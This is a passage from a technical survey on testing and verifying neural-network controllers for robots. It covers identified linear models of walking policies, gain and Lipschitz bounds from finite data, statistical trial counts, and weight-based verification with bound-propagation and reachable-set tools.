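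A model can also predict a robot's movement very well on average without being able to identify the better of two similar commands. Li replayed the Go2 simulation from identical states with different commands and found that always choosing the best one would have saved 5.2% of the mechanical work. A program that tried to choose from the available information saved only 0.55% more than picking the same commands equally often at random. Its typical error in predicting the effect of a command was 11.6%, more than twice the possible saving.

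Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning of Heterogeneous Locomotion Dynamics under Reinforcement Learning Policies*, pushed a walking robot sideways with forces of 0, 30 and 60 newtons, which its sensors didn't report. The same observed state and command led to clearly different sideways speeds and rolling motions. A model fitted to all the data together predicts something in between, which may match none of the three cases, and more data of the same kind wouldn't fix this. Its prediction also shifts if one force becomes more common, even though the robot's response to each force is unchanged. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model fitted in advance, as in the Cassie study, will lose accuracy when conditions differ from those in its data. Their method keeps updating the model while the robot works and gives less weight to measurements that seem to come from unusual conditions.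 With it, a four-legged robot with an arm followed target positions with errors of about a centimetre.

### Training a policy to be predictable

If a policy's response is hard to model, developers can change the policy. Li and colleagues had suggested rewarding linear behaviour as future work. *ReCo* (Sima, Gao and colleagues, 2026) did something close to this for a Go2 carrying a six-joint arm. The goal was for the arm's tip to follow a precise path while the robot walked, so the planner had to predict how the body would move.

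Four terms were added to the reward. The first favours a specific smooth response to each command, and the second favours body movements that repeat from one stride to the next. The third penalises a lasting difference between command and response. The fourth penalises differences in how simulated robots with different masses, loads, friction and motor strength respond to the same commands.

They then identified the loop with steps, ramps and chirps, as Li and colleagues had done. Each of the three speeds has a first-order model,

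dv/dt = (kc − v)/τ,

where c is the command, k the steady gain and τ the time constant. For height, pitch and roll, they added sine waves at one and two cycles per stride, which grow or shrink with walking speed. These terms represent the regular bobbing that the Cassie models had to treat as error, and they reduced the typical error in predicted height from 6.5 to 3.6 millimetres.

Sima and colleagues tested predictions 0.25, 0.5 and 1 second ahead on 36 new recordings, without correcting them along the way. The mean squared error was 10.5% of the output's variance for a policy trained without the extra terms and 4.2% for the policy trained to be predictable. The latter's error was no larger at one second than at half a second. On the scale used for Cassie, these errors correspond to fits of roughly 68% and 80%. This is the clearest evidence that a very simple model can predict a learned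 walking policy over a useful period, and it also shows that the model's accuracy depends on how the policy was trained.

Changing how the policy was trained reduced the arm's position error more than modelling the policy did. In simulated tests on uneven ground, the typical error was 25.7 centimetres with neither change, 23.2 with the identified model alone, 16.6 with the new training alone, and 13.5 with both. The identified model slightly increased the arm's orientation error, with or without the new training, possibly because it treats each channel separately and misses interactions between them. On the real robot, with cameras tracking its position, the average position error over eight paths was 7.6 centimetres, and the new training reduced the error by 29%.

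These results also show that stable poles in the models do not guarantee that the robot will stay upright, since it fell in 3 of 100 simulated runs. Each first-order model has a pole at −1/τ, which is negative for any positive τ, so the model is stable whatever the data.

There is less evidence for flying robots. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (2020) reports the frequencies in the motor signals of learned flight controllers. Its own controllers were smoother than an earlier learned controller called Neuroflight, with a peak at about 130 Hz compared with 330 Hz. The motor signals were noisier in real flight than in simulation. These measurements describe the controller's output but don't provide a model of how the aircraft responds to commands.

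The linearity finding has partial support. Sima and colleagues show that simple linear models can predict the speeds of a second robot, but mostly after training that aimed to make them predictable this way. Neither they nor the other groups repeated the tests for a frequency limit or for interactions between commands, or used the silent-frequency method.

### Finding a simpler controller that behaves the same way

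The studies described so far model the robot and policy together. In two others, researchers looked for a readable controller that could replace the network. In *Decoding Motor Skills of AI and Human Policies*, Yuan, McGreavy and colleagues trained a policy to keep a simulated Valkyrie, NASA's 129-kilogram humanoid, on its feet after a push. The policy receives 47 measurements and sets 11 joint positions 25 times per second. Depending on the strength of the push, it recovers by shifting pressure under its feet, bending at the hips, rising onto its toes or taking a step.

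Yuan and colleagues then looked for a conventional controller that would produce the same movement of the robot's centre of mass. The best match treats the robot as a single point and minimises jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. At each moment it plans a path x(t) that minimises

½∫(d³x/dt³)² dt

and brings the point to rest at a chosen place and time. They fitted the time to data from the policy, and a separate program chose where to step. Across 2,000 trials, R² was 0.95 for forward movement and 0.91 for vertical movement. They also tried other controllers and more detailed models of the body, which fitted less well.

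They suggest that the network may internally treat the robot as a point and try to minimise jerk, but the fit is too weak a test to show this. For a minimum-jerk movement from rest at one place to rest at another, a straight-line prediction, which assumes constant speed, gives an R² of 0.92. Half a cosine wave, which is smooth but doesn't minimise jerk, gives 0.994. Recovering from a push involves more varied paths, but many rules that bring a body smoothly to rest at the same place and time will still produce similar paths. Also, the reward favoured an upright posture, a steady centre of mass, evenly loaded feet and low power use, but didn't include jerk.

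The same minimum-jerk controller also matched recordings of people recovering from pushes, with an average R² of 0.86 for forward and 0.83 for vertical movement. The match may reflect a shared principle, or it may be that any body of this shape has to move in a similar way to stay upright. Yuan and colleagues want to replace the network on the robot with the readable controller, which avoids the need to certify the network. A proof about the replacement would not show what the original network does after a push that neither controller has encountered.

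In *Smart Magnetic Microrobots Learn to Swim with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Behrens and Ruder (2022) replaced a learned policy on real hardware. Their robot is a spiral of magnetic gel, 4.4 millimetres long, that swims around a ring-shaped channel when electromagnets below it produce a rotating field. Every 0.9 seconds, the policy set the strength and timing of the currents in two sets of coils. It learned by trial and error on the same equipment, in at most 100,000 steps.

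Behrens and Ruder plotted 3,000 of the policy's actions against the robot's position in the ring. The strength of one current and the timing of the other varied with position, and the remaining two settings stayed nearly constant. They fitted a sine wave to each of the two varying settings and controlled the robot with these formulas alone. The robot swam faster than under any of the learned policies. A second version, with a square wave for the current's strength, did slightly worse than the network.

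The formulas did better partly because they left out some of what the network does. Before fitting them, Behrens and Ruder discarded every action that had moved the robot forward by less than 3 degrees, including those that moved it backwards. The formulas also use only the robot's position, while the network received the time remaining and its previous action as well. Leaving these things out is a sensible way to build a better controller, but the discarded actions matter most to someone who has to predict the original network, and the formulas can't be used to tell when they occur.

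## Can finite data give a guaranteed bound?

Li and colleagues could not guarantee that Cassie would avoid obstacles because they had no bound on how far the robot's behavior might deviate from their model. Such a bound has to cover untested inputs, and whether a finite number of tests can establish it depends mainly on what the tester already knows about the controller.

### Gain, Lipschitz constant and passivity

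Engineers can sometimes prove that a loop is stable from a single number for each of its parts. The most common such number is the L2 gain, which is the largest ratio of output size to input size, ‖y‖/‖x‖, over all allowed input signals. The size of a signal x, written ‖x‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared values over time. The clipped controller from the earlier examples (−2x, limited to between −1 and 1) has an L2 gain of 2, because its output is at most twice the size of its input.

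The Lipschitz constant L instead bounds changes in the output. It is the smallest number for which any two inputs a distance d apart give outputs at most L·d apart. Consider a controller that outputs 0 until x reaches 1, rises linearly to 1 at x = 1.05 and stays there. Its gain is only 1/1.05, or about 0.95, but its Lipschitz constant is 20. If a controller outputs zero for a zero input, its gain can't exceed L, because comparing any input x with zero shows that the output's size is at most L·|x|.

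A third property is passivity. Koch, Montenbruck and Allgöwer (2019), in *Sampling Strategies for Data-Driven Inference of Input-Output System Properties*, call a system passive if the product of its input and output, added up over time, is never negative. If the input is a force and the output a velocity, this product is power, so a passive system never gives out more energy than it has taken in. Under mild conditions, two passive systems connected in negative feedback form a stable loop, however large their gains.

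Koch and colleagues also measure a system's shortage of passivity, which is the smallest s for which the sum of input times output is always at least −s‖y‖². The toy plant from the first section, dx/dt = x + u, has a shortage of 1 if we treat x as its output. A controller can make up for this by always pushing back with a force somewhat larger than x.

### The small-gain theorem

Suppose a controller has a gain of at most γ₁ and the plant a gain of at most γ₂. The small-gain theorem states that the loop is stable if γ₁γ₂ is less than 1. To see why, let a disturbance d enter at the controller's input, and let e be the total signal the controller receives. The controller and plant together return a signal no larger than γ₁γ₂‖e‖, so

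‖e‖ ≤ ‖d‖ + γ₁γ₂‖e‖, which gives ‖e‖ ≤ ‖d‖/(1 − γ₁γ₂).

If the controller's gain is at most 2 and the plant's is at most 0.4, their product is at most 0.8, and the signal in the loop is never more than five times as large as the disturbance. The argument uses nothing else about the controller, so it applies to a neural network of any size. But it needs an upper bound on the gain. If the tester had measured a gain of 2 and the true gain were 2.6, the product would be 1.04 and the proof would fail.

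The theorem doesn't apply directly to a plant that is unstable by itself, because such a plant has no finite gain. The toy plant and most walking robots are unstable in this sense. An engineer can still use the theorem by splitting the controller into a known rule that stabilises the plant and a remainder r. With the rule u = −2x, the toy loop becomes dx/dt = −x + r. The gain from r to x is 1, so the loop is stable if the gain from x to r is less than 1.

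A fitted model of a network could serve as the known rule in such a proof, but the engineer would need a bound on the fit's worst error instead of its average error. For the clipped controller, the remainder is zero up to |x| = 0.5, and beyond that it is 2 − 1/|x| times the size of x. This ratio reaches 1 at |x| = 1, where the loop can no longer recover.

### Why a tight bound needs tests everywhere

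Each test gives a lower bound on the gain, since the largest ratio can't be smaller than one the tester has measured. To get an upper bound, the tester has to rule out larger ratios at untested inputs. A known Lipschitz constant L makes this possible. If an input of 1 gives an output of 0.5 and L is 3, an input of 1.1 can't give more than 0.8.

Sharf (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Data-Driven Inference of the L2-gain*, worked out how many tests this takes. The tester in this analysis knows L, sees every output without noise and may choose each input after seeing the earlier results. The tester must then state a number that is never below the true gain and at most ε above it. The method has to succeed for every system with Lipschitz constant L. The proof that this needs many tests compares two systems:

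1. The first system outputs zero for every input, so its gain is zero. The tester tries N inputs and sees N zeros.
2. The second system also outputs zero at those N inputs. Between them, its output grows as fast as L allows. At an input x, the output has size L·ρ(x), where ρ(x) is the distance from x to the nearest tested input.
3. The two systems give identical data. Choosing inputs adaptively doesn't help, because identical answers lead to identical next choices. The tester therefore states the same number for both.
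4. That number can't exceed ε, or it would be too high for the first system. It also can't be below the second system's gain, so that gain is at most ε.
5. The second system's gain is at least L·ρ(x)/‖x‖ for every allowed x. Every allowed input must therefore lie within (ε/L)‖x‖ of a tested one.

A tight bound therefore needs tests that cover the whole input set. If L/ε is 10, the distance from any allowed input to the nearest tested one must be at most a tenth of that input's size. Sharf shows that the number of tests needed grows as (L/ε)ⁿ, where n is the dimension of the input set, or how many independent numbers are needed to specify an input. Ignoring constants, L/ε = 10 means 100 tests for n = 2 and ten billion for n = 10.

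Ten is a small dimension for a robot. For a controller without memory, n is the number of observations, and Cassie's policy receives far more than ten. If we test the whole loop, each input is a signal over time. Li and colleagues filtered Cassie's commands to keep them below 0.5 Hz, so ten seconds of one command can be specified with about ten numbers. Ten billion tests of ten seconds each would take about 3,200 years, and varying all four commands would raise n to about 40. If no finite number of tests can cover the input set at the required spacing, finite data can't give a guaranteed bound.

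Sharf's result is about tight bounds, and loose ones can require very few tests. If the input set contains the negative of each of its members, testing the smallest input and its negative gives a bound within √2·L of the true gain. If the controller outputs zero at rest, L is a valid bound and needs no tests. With L = 2 and a plant gain of 0.4, this bound would prove the loop stable. The tester needs to cover the input set only when L is too large for this proof.

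### Why bounding the gain costs as much as a model

Sharf shows that estimating the gain does not take much less data than modelling the whole system, even though the gain is a single number. Suppose the tests are close enough together that every allowed x lies within (ε/2L)‖x‖ of a tested input. Take any function that has Lipschitz constant L and passes through the data. It agrees with the true system at the nearest tested input, and between that input and x the output of each can change by at most (ε/2)‖x‖. The two outputs therefore differ by at most ε‖x‖ at x, so the function models the whole system with a guaranteed relative error of ε.

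This spacing is half as wide as a gain bound requires. Sharf also shows that if ε is less than L/2, enough tests to bound the gain within ε are also enough to model the system within 4ε. At equal accuracy, modeling the system in ten dimensions could still take about a thousand times as many tests as bounding the gain, because the spacing is halved. But as ε shrinks, both numbers of tests grow at the same rate, so a tester can't avoid that growth by seeking only a gain bound.

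### Where would the Lipschitz constant come from?

Sharf also proves that if the tester doesn't know L and there are infinitely many possible inputs, no finite number of tests can give a tight bound. Measuring L is difficult for the same reason as measuring the gain, because the steepest slope between two tested inputs is only a lower bound. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, points out that nobody can estimate an upper bound on L from data without sampling every input. Keslin instead constructs a lower confidence bound and proves that it converges to L as the number of sampled points grows. Lowering the confidence level makes the estimate exceed L more often, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

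Other methods extrapolate from the slopes. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes one by Wood and colleagues. The tester draws a batch of pairs of data points, records the steepest slope in the batch and repeats this many times. The tester then fits these maxima with a probability distribution that has an upper limit, and uses that limit as the estimate of L. This works well if the steep places are typical of the rest of the function. But suppose a controller follows −2x except for a spike 0.001 wide somewhere in a range of width 2. A thousand random tests have a 61% chance of missing the spike. Every measured slope would then have size 2, and the estimate of L would be 2.

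*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) gives an upper bound on the probability that random sampling fails to find a good estimate. With N samples and q inputs, the bound is 3·exp(−Nκδ^(2q−1)), where δ is the permitted error and κ depends on q. If δ = 0.1 and κ is ignored, ten inputs require 10¹⁶ times as many samples as two inputs for the same bound.

A tester without the weights therefore has to get L from somewhere else. The developer may have trained the network in a way that limits L, but the tester then has to trust the developer or find someone who can compute a bound from the weights. A limit on the output is easier to confirm, because an engineer can build one into the motor or its software. If the output never exceeds 1, the gain is at most 2 for all inputs larger than 0.5. This limit does not bound the slope, and the gain could be much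 larger for small inputs.

### If the system is linear

Much less data is needed if the system is known to be linear, because a linear system that can produce two behaviours can also produce any weighted sum of them. We can slide a window of T time steps along one long recording to get many short ones. According to Willems' fundamental lemma, if the input was persistently exciting, every behaviour of length T that the system can produce is a weighted sum of these windows. *Determining optimal input-output properties* (Koch, Berberich and colleagues, 2020) uses this to check a gain bound for all inputs of a given length by testing a single matrix built from one recording.

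Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues (2025) state in *Control-Oriented System Identification* that the lemma needs a recording of at least (m + 1)(k + T) − 1 samples for a system with m inputs, k state variables and an input of T steps. The table compares this length with Sharf's growth rate for L/ε = 10, using one input and three state variables, as in each of the fitted Cassie models. Here n = T, because an input of T steps takes T numbers to specify.

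| Length of behaviour, T | Samples if linear | Separate experiments if only L is known |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 100 |
| 10 | 25 | 10 billion |
| 100 | 205 | 10¹⁰⁰ |

Even for linear systems, the lemma assumes noise-free measurements, and the basic test covers only behaviours of length T. *From time series to dissipativity of linear systems with dynamic supply rates* (2026) notes that a property verified over a finite horizon doesn't in general hold over an unlimited one. For example, a disturbance that grows by 1% per step is only about 10% larger after ten steps, but about 21,000 times larger after a thousand.

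Noise brings back the difficulty Sharf found for nonlinear systems. *Minimax Lower Bounds for H∞-Norm Estimation* (Tu, Boczar and Recht, 2018) studies filters whose output is a weighted sum of the last r inputs. If the tester fixes the inputs in advance, estimating the gain takes as many noisy experiments as estimating all r weights, in the worst case and up to a constant factor. Adapting the inputs to earlier results can reduce the number by a factor of at most about log r, which is 4.6 for r = 100. In the paper's experiments, fitting a model and calculating its gain did about as well as the best adaptive methods.

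One of those adaptive methods, from Koch and colleagues' work on sampling strategies, is simple to carry out. The tester applies a signal, records the output, plays it backwards into the system and reverses the result, which is then rescaled and used as the next test signal. For a linear system, repeating this from almost any starting signal converges to the signal that the system amplifies most. The measured ratios of output to input approach the gain from below, so a tester who stops early has an underestimate, while the small-gain theorem requires an upper bound.

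A neural controller is linear only within limited regions. From recordings of the clipped controller with |x| up to 0.5, the lemma would predict an output of −8 at x = 4, where the controller outputs −1. The gain bound of 2 still holds here because the controller responds less strongly outside the tested range. If it responded more strongly there, the bound would be false and the recordings would look the same. Sivaranjani and colleagues report that nobody knows how to extend the lemma to general nonlinear systems, though researchers have begun to develop nonlinear versions.

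### If the disturbances are bounded

Real measurements contain disturbances, and several systems usually fit the data equally well. If the tester knows a limit on the disturbances, they can prove the property for every system consistent with the data. *A New Noise Model for Data-driven Control* (2026) explains that the property must hold for all of these systems because we can't distinguish the true one from the others.

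Suppose the state of a plant follows x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t), where a is unknown and the disturbance w never exceeds 0.01 in magnitude. The tester starts at x = 1 with u = 0 and measures 0.9 next, so a lies between 0.89 and 0.91. The gain from u to x is 1/(1 − a), which is then guaranteed to be below 11.2. If the tester had started at x = 0.1 and measured 0.09, a could be anything from 0.8 to 1. The gain could then be arbitrarily large, and the test would give no bound.

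For systems with several states, engineers look for a storage function V(x), which acts like stored energy. A system is dissipative if V never increases by more than a chosen supply at each step. If the supply is γ²u² − y², summing over the steps from rest shows that the L2 gain is at most γ. If one V works for every system that fits the data, this bound holds for all of them over any length of time. The same method tests for passivity if the supply is u·y.

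Koch, Berberich and Allgöwer (2020), in *Provably robust verification of dissipativity properties from data*, tried this on two connected water tanks. The input was a pump's voltage and the outputs were the two water levels, measured every 0.4 seconds for 18 seconds. They first used standard identification, which gave a gain of 6.85 for a model based on the physics of the tanks and 5.20 for a plain least-squares fit. They then calculated bounds for all the linear systems that fitted the data under different limits on the disturbance.

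| Assumed limit on the disturbance | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.0077 or less | No linear system fits the data |
| 0.008 | Gain of at most 7.92 |
| 0.0115 or more | No bound found |

The bound of 7.92 is 16% higher than the gain of the physical model and 52% higher than that of the least-squares fit. An engineer who relied on the least-squares fit might have designed an unstable loop. But the bound is only as reliable as the disturbance limit of 0.008. Koch and colleagues argue that the results indicate a reasonable range for the limit. The data show that it must be above 0.0077, but they can't rule out larger disturbances.

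More data don't always improve the bound. In a simulation of a mass on a spring, Sivaranjani and colleagues found that going from 7 samples to 21 ruled out more systems but hardly changed the bound on the gain. The extra samples had not excluded the systems with the highest gains, partly because the input was a slow cosine wave.

Neural controllers satisfy the assumption of bounded disturbances better than most physical systems do, because a network on a computer gives the same output for the same input, apart from small rounding errors. But if the policy adds Gaussian noise to its actions, the disturbance is unbounded unless something clips the result. For a whole robot, the disturbances also include slips and shoves, and nobody can determine their maximum size from past records.

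Treating the disturbances as bounded can also handle nonlinearity. Sivaranjani and colleagues note that the disturbance term can include whatever the linear model leaves out. For the clipped controller with |x| up to 0.6, the difference from −2x never exceeds 0.2. But to use such a limit for an unknown network, the tester must know that it holds at untested inputs, which again requires a Lipschitz constant or something similar.

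### If the structure is known

Sharf's proof relies on a system that can rise and fall anywhere between the tests. Knowing the form of the controller's equations rules out most such systems. A cubic polynomial of ten inputs has 286 coefficients, so 286 well-chosen noise-free tests determine it completely, compared with about ten billion if the tester knows only L. Sivaranjani and colleagues describe methods that verify gain bounds for polynomial systems from noisy data. They also describe methods that approximate other nonlinear systems by polynomials, but a guarantee then requires a bound on the approximation error.

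Like a polynomial, a neural network has a known form, which the extraction attacks described earlier exploit. Carlini and colleagues needed about 3 million queries for their network with 784 inputs, whereas covering its input space at L/ε = 10 would take about 10⁷⁸⁴. If a network's owner won't reveal the weights, a tester can also use extraction to recover a copy and compute a bound on the Lipschitz constant from it. The limits on these attacks still apply, and the tester also has to be right about the type of network. If the real controller also contains a rule that switches to different behaviour in an emergency, a proof about the recovered network may not cover that behaviour.

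A tester who doesn't know L can still bound the output if it never decreases as one input grows. Between two tests that differ only in that input, the output must lie between the two measured values. Developers can build a network whose output never decreases in this way, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee it.

### Statistical guarantees

The bounds so far cover the worst case. A tester who can accept a small chance of failure needs much less knowledge of the controller. Suppose each trial is a complete run of the robot, drawn at random and independently from a fixed distribution of starting states, floors and disturbances. If a fraction p of runs would end in failure, the probability that N trials all succeed is

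(1 − p)ᴺ.

If the true failure rate were above 1%, a tester would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of seeing 1,375 independent trials without a failure. This number is ln(0.000001)/ln(0.99), or 1,374.6, rounded up. It doesn't depend on the dimension of the input set, the size of the network or its Lipschitz constant. For 95% confidence, 299 trials would be enough.

The result describes how reliable the procedure is. It doesn't mean this particular robot has a one-in-a-million probability of failing more than 1% of the time, because that probability also depends on how likely we thought a high failure rate was before the trials. The tester must also choose the controller before the trials and leave it unchanged. If the robot falls in trial 900 and engineers retrain it, the tester has to restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different controller.

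The required number of trials grows in proportion to 1/p. To exclude a failure rate above one in a billion with the same confidence, the tester would need about 14 billion trials without a failure. Random trials are therefore practical for showing that failures are uncommon, but not for showing that they are extremely rare.

The guarantee also applies only to the distribution the trials were drawn from. Suppose a robot always falls on ice, and ice appears in one trial in a thousand. The chance that 1,375 trials include no ice is 25%. The conclusion that fewer than 1% of runs fail would be correct for the test conditions, but if the owner then uses the robot where a fifth of the floors are icy, it will fall in at least a fifth of its runs. If no situation is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in testing. In this example,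 ice is 200 times as common in use, and the tester may not have thought to record it.

A tester also can't apply the small-gain theorem with a statistical bound on the gain. If 1,375 random inputs all produce ratios below 2, the tester can conclude, with the same confidence, that at most 1% of inputs drawn this way produce a ratio of 2 or more. But the theorem needs the bound to hold for every signal in the loop, and the loop creates its own signals. If the controller strongly amplifies one rare oscillation, feedback can sustain that oscillation and make it grow. Testing complete runs of the loop avoids this problem because the trials then include whatever signals the feedback produces.

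### Refuting a model

Data can refute a bound much more easily than they can support one. One pair of tests disproves a claimed Lipschitz constant L if the outputs differ by more than L times the distance between the inputs. Koch and colleagues make a similar point about Willems' lemma. A recording that isn't persistently exciting can't confirm that a linear system has a property, but it can still show that the system lacks it, because every weighted sum of the recorded windows is a behaviour the system can produce.

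Model invalidation is the systematic version of this. Engineers state a model together with a limit on its errors, and check whether any disturbance within the limit could have produced the data. In the example above, the tester claimed that x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) with an error of at most 0.01, and the first measurement put a between 0.89 and 0.91. Suppose a second test starts at x = 2 with u = 0 and gives 1.9. Then a must lie between 0.945 and 0.955. No value of a satisfies both conditions, so the claim is false. Either the plant isn't linear or the disturbances are larger than 0.01.

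The tester could keep the model by raising the error limit to 0.034, since a value of about 0.933 then fits both tests. Similarly, the water-tank results rule out every linear model with a disturbance limit of 0.0077 or less but allow some with a limit of 0.008. In both cases, the larger limit is only the smallest, or nearly the smallest, that the data haven't yet contradicted. More successful tests can't by themselves prove that the limit always holds, as Sharf's two systems show. The model that always outputs zero passes every test, while the real system may rise between tests.

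While a neural controller is in use, software can keep applying the same check by comparing each new measurement with the claimed bound and switching to a simpler controller if the measurement violates it. This protects the robot only if the violation appears early enough for the simpler controller to recover.

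## What can be proved when the weights are available?

The company that trained a network has its weights, so it knows the controller exactly. It can calculate limits on the network's output that hold for every input in a range, including untested ones. These calculations treat the network as a long formula, so they work even if nobody can name a concept inside it. The uncertain part of the loop is the plant, whose equations still have to come from physics or data.

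### Derivatives at an operating point

With the weights, ordinary training software can compute a controller's gain at any point as a derivative, whereas an outside tester needs a test signal to estimate it. The clipped controller from the earlier examples (u = −2x, limited to between −1 and 1) has a derivative of −2 while |x| is below 0.5 and 0 beyond that. Near x = 0, substituting u = −2x into the toy plant, dx/dt = x + u, gives dx/dt = (1 − 2)x, so the loop's pole is −1.

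*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* uses the same calculation near the target state. One of its plants is the Lorenz system, three equations known for chaotic motion. Under the neural controller, the loop's slowest pole at the origin is −2.67. This pole comes from the plant's third variable, which decays at a rate of 8/3 near the origin whatever the controller does.

Poles show whether the loop is stable only near the resting point, and derivatives taken elsewhere can be misleading. At x = 0.7, the clipped controller's derivative is zero and the linearised toy loop has a pole at +1, but the real loop still returns to zero from there. To prove anything about a whole region, an engineer needs bounds that hold throughout it.

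### Ranking hidden units with Gramians

Derivatives can also describe what happens inside the network. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) proposes ranking hidden units with Gramians, matrices that control engineers use to decide which parts of a large linear model they can drop. For a system with hidden state h and input u, where h(k+1) = Ah(k) + Bu(k), the controllability Gramian adds up how strongly past inputs can push each direction of h, and the observability Gramian adds up how strongly each direction affects later outputs. The square roots of the eigenvalues of their product, called Hankel singular values, are large for directions that inputs can push strongly and that strongly affect the output.

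A feedforward network carries no state from one time step to the next, so A is zero and the Gramians reduce to BBᵀ and CᵀC. B contains the derivatives of the hidden units with respect to the inputs, and C contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the last hidden layer. Both Gramians therefore depend only on derivatives at a single input.

Moon's first toy network has one input, two layers of two units and one output. At an input of 0.5, B is (0.740, −0.238, 0.464, 0.073) and C is (0, 0, 0.689, −0.438). The only non-zero Hankel singular value is 0.288. The importance scores of the four units are 0.191, 0.020, 0.075 and 0.002, so the first unit of the first layer ranks highest.

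We can get 0.288 without Gramians by multiplying C by B, which gives 0.689 × 0.464 − 0.438 × 0.073 = 0.288. This is the slope of the output at that input. For any feedforward network, the Hankel singular values are the singular values of the matrix of derivatives from inputs to outputs. Someone with query access could estimate this matrix by changing each input slightly.

Having the weights does make it possible to rank the units, but the ranking has problems. With a single input, a unit's score is proportional to the square of its entry in B, so it ignores how much that unit affects the output. A unit that responds strongly to the input would rank highest even if later layers cancelled its effect. Rescaling a ReLU unit by a factor of 10 leaves the network's output unchanged but would raise the unit's score a hundredfold relative to the others.

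The ranking also changes with the input. Moon's second network has two inputs, two outputs and six hidden units. Its largest Hankel singular value is 0.198 at one input and falls to 0.060 at another, where many units are nearly off and different units dominate. Moon presents the method as a starting point and suggests extending it to networks with internal dynamics. In those networks A isn't zero, so the Gramians could show which internal directions carry information over time.

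### Bounding the output over a box

Proofs about a range of inputs usually start with a box, which gives each input a lower and an upper limit. The aim is to find limits on the output that hold everywhere in the box. We can do this by hand for the clipped controller, written as a network of two ReLU units:

u = 1 − 2·ReLU(x + 0.5) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.5).

Let x lie between 0 and 1, where the true output lies between −1 and 0. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, calculates a range for each unit separately. The first unit's output lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and the second's between 0 and 0.5, so u lies between 1 − 3 + 0 = −2 and 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. These limits are correct but loose. The lower limit would require the first unit to be at its maximum, which happens only at x = 1, and the second to be at zero, which happens only when x is at most 0.5.

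A better method keeps track of how each unit depends on x. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a leading verification program does this. It encloses each unit between two straight lines. If a unit's input z is positive throughout the box, the unit's output is exactly z, and if z is negative throughout, the output is zero. If z can range from l, which is negative, to h, which is positive, the output lies below the line h(z − l)/(h − l) and above the line αz, for any α between 0 and 1. For the clipped controller, the steps are:

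1. The first unit is on throughout the box, so its output is x + 0.5. The formula becomes u = −2x + 2·ReLU(x − 0.5).
2. The second unit's input ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, so its output is at most 0.5x. Therefore u ≤ −2x + x = −x.
3. The second unit's output is at least α(x − 0.5). With α = 1, this gives u ≥ −2x + 2x − 1 = −1.
4. Since −x is at most 0 in the box, u lies between −1 and 0, which is the exact range.

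With α = 0, the lower limit would have been −2, so the program searches for good values of α. In a deeper network, it replaces units with lines one layer at a time, working back from the output to the input. Each pass takes about as much computation as a gradient.

If the limits are still too loose, the program splits the box and tries each part separately, a method called branch and bound. Straight lines fit the units more closely in smaller boxes, and more units stay on or off throughout each box. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The program also searches for counterexamples by following gradients. It ends by reporting that the property holds, that a particular input violates it, or that it ran out of time.

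The program can bound a network's derivatives in the same way, which provides the Lipschitz constant that an outside tester can't measure. For the clipped controller, the cruder method of multiplying the norms of the two layers' weights gives 4, while bounding the derivative gives the correct value, 2. An engineer could use this bound in the small-gain theorem.

### Chaining the bounds into reachable sets

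A reachable set contains every state the loop could be in after a given time. Engineers usually calculate a larger set that is certain to contain it. If this larger set never includes an unsafe state, the loop is safe for that time.

Suppose we approximate the toy plant in steps of 0.1, so the next state is x + 0.1(x + u) = 1.1x + 0.1u. If x starts between 0.3 and 0.4, the controller's output u lies between −0.8 and −0.6. Treating the two ranges as independent puts the next state between 0.25 and 0.38. But u is −2x here, so the next state is 0.9x, which lies between 0.27 and 0.36. The overestimate grows with each step. After seven steps, the state has moved closer to zero and its true range has narrowed to between 0.14 and 0.19, but the calculated range has widened to between −0.15 and 0.48.

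Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) measured this effect in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, using a simulated rover steering around an obstacle. The rover's state has three variables, and its controller is a ReLU network with two layers of 128 units. The controller's estimate of position could be wrong by up to half a metre in each direction, and its estimate of heading by up to 0.1 radians. The researchers stored on a grid of states how close the rover would come to the obstacle under the worst possible errors, instead of chaining sets. The program α,β-CROWN bounded the steering at each grid point.

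The grid method gave a tighter result than NNV, a widely used program that chains sets. The region from which NNV couldn't rule out a collision was 1.9 times as large for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. The grid method took 27 seconds on a graphics processor, and NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 ordinary processor cores. However, a grid with 100 points per variable has a million points for three variables and a trillion for six. The grid solution is also numerical, so a strict proof would need a bound on the numerical error.

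In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) handle up to six state variables without such a grid. They calculate most of the steps forward from the starting states and the last few backward from the unsafe states. If no forward set contains an unsafe state, and the last forward set doesn't overlap any backward set, no path can reach an unsafe state. A similar calculation from the goal shows that every path reaches it. The table gives the time taken to prove both properties for networks of three sizes.

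| Plant | Steps | Forward only | Forward and backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 20 | 2–3 seconds | 17–26 seconds |
| Car, 4 state variables | 50 | 19–49 minutes | 9–13 minutes |
| Aircraft attitude, 6 state variables | 10 | 1.6–2.0 hours | 3.0–4.1 hours |

The backward steps shortened the running time for the car but lengthened it for the other two plants. Running time depended far more on the plant than on the size of the network, even though the largest networks had four times as many neurons as the smallest. The calculated sets can also be correct but too large to be useful. For the aircraft, an earlier method's backward set had over 2,900 times the volume of the one Akinwande and colleagues calculated.

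### Checking a Lyapunov function

Reachable sets cover a limited number of steps, but a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls along every path, can prove that the loop settles however long it runs. The first section proved by algebra that x² falls in the toy loop whenever |x| is below 1 and not zero. A verification program can reach the same result without using the fact that the network is a clipped straight line.

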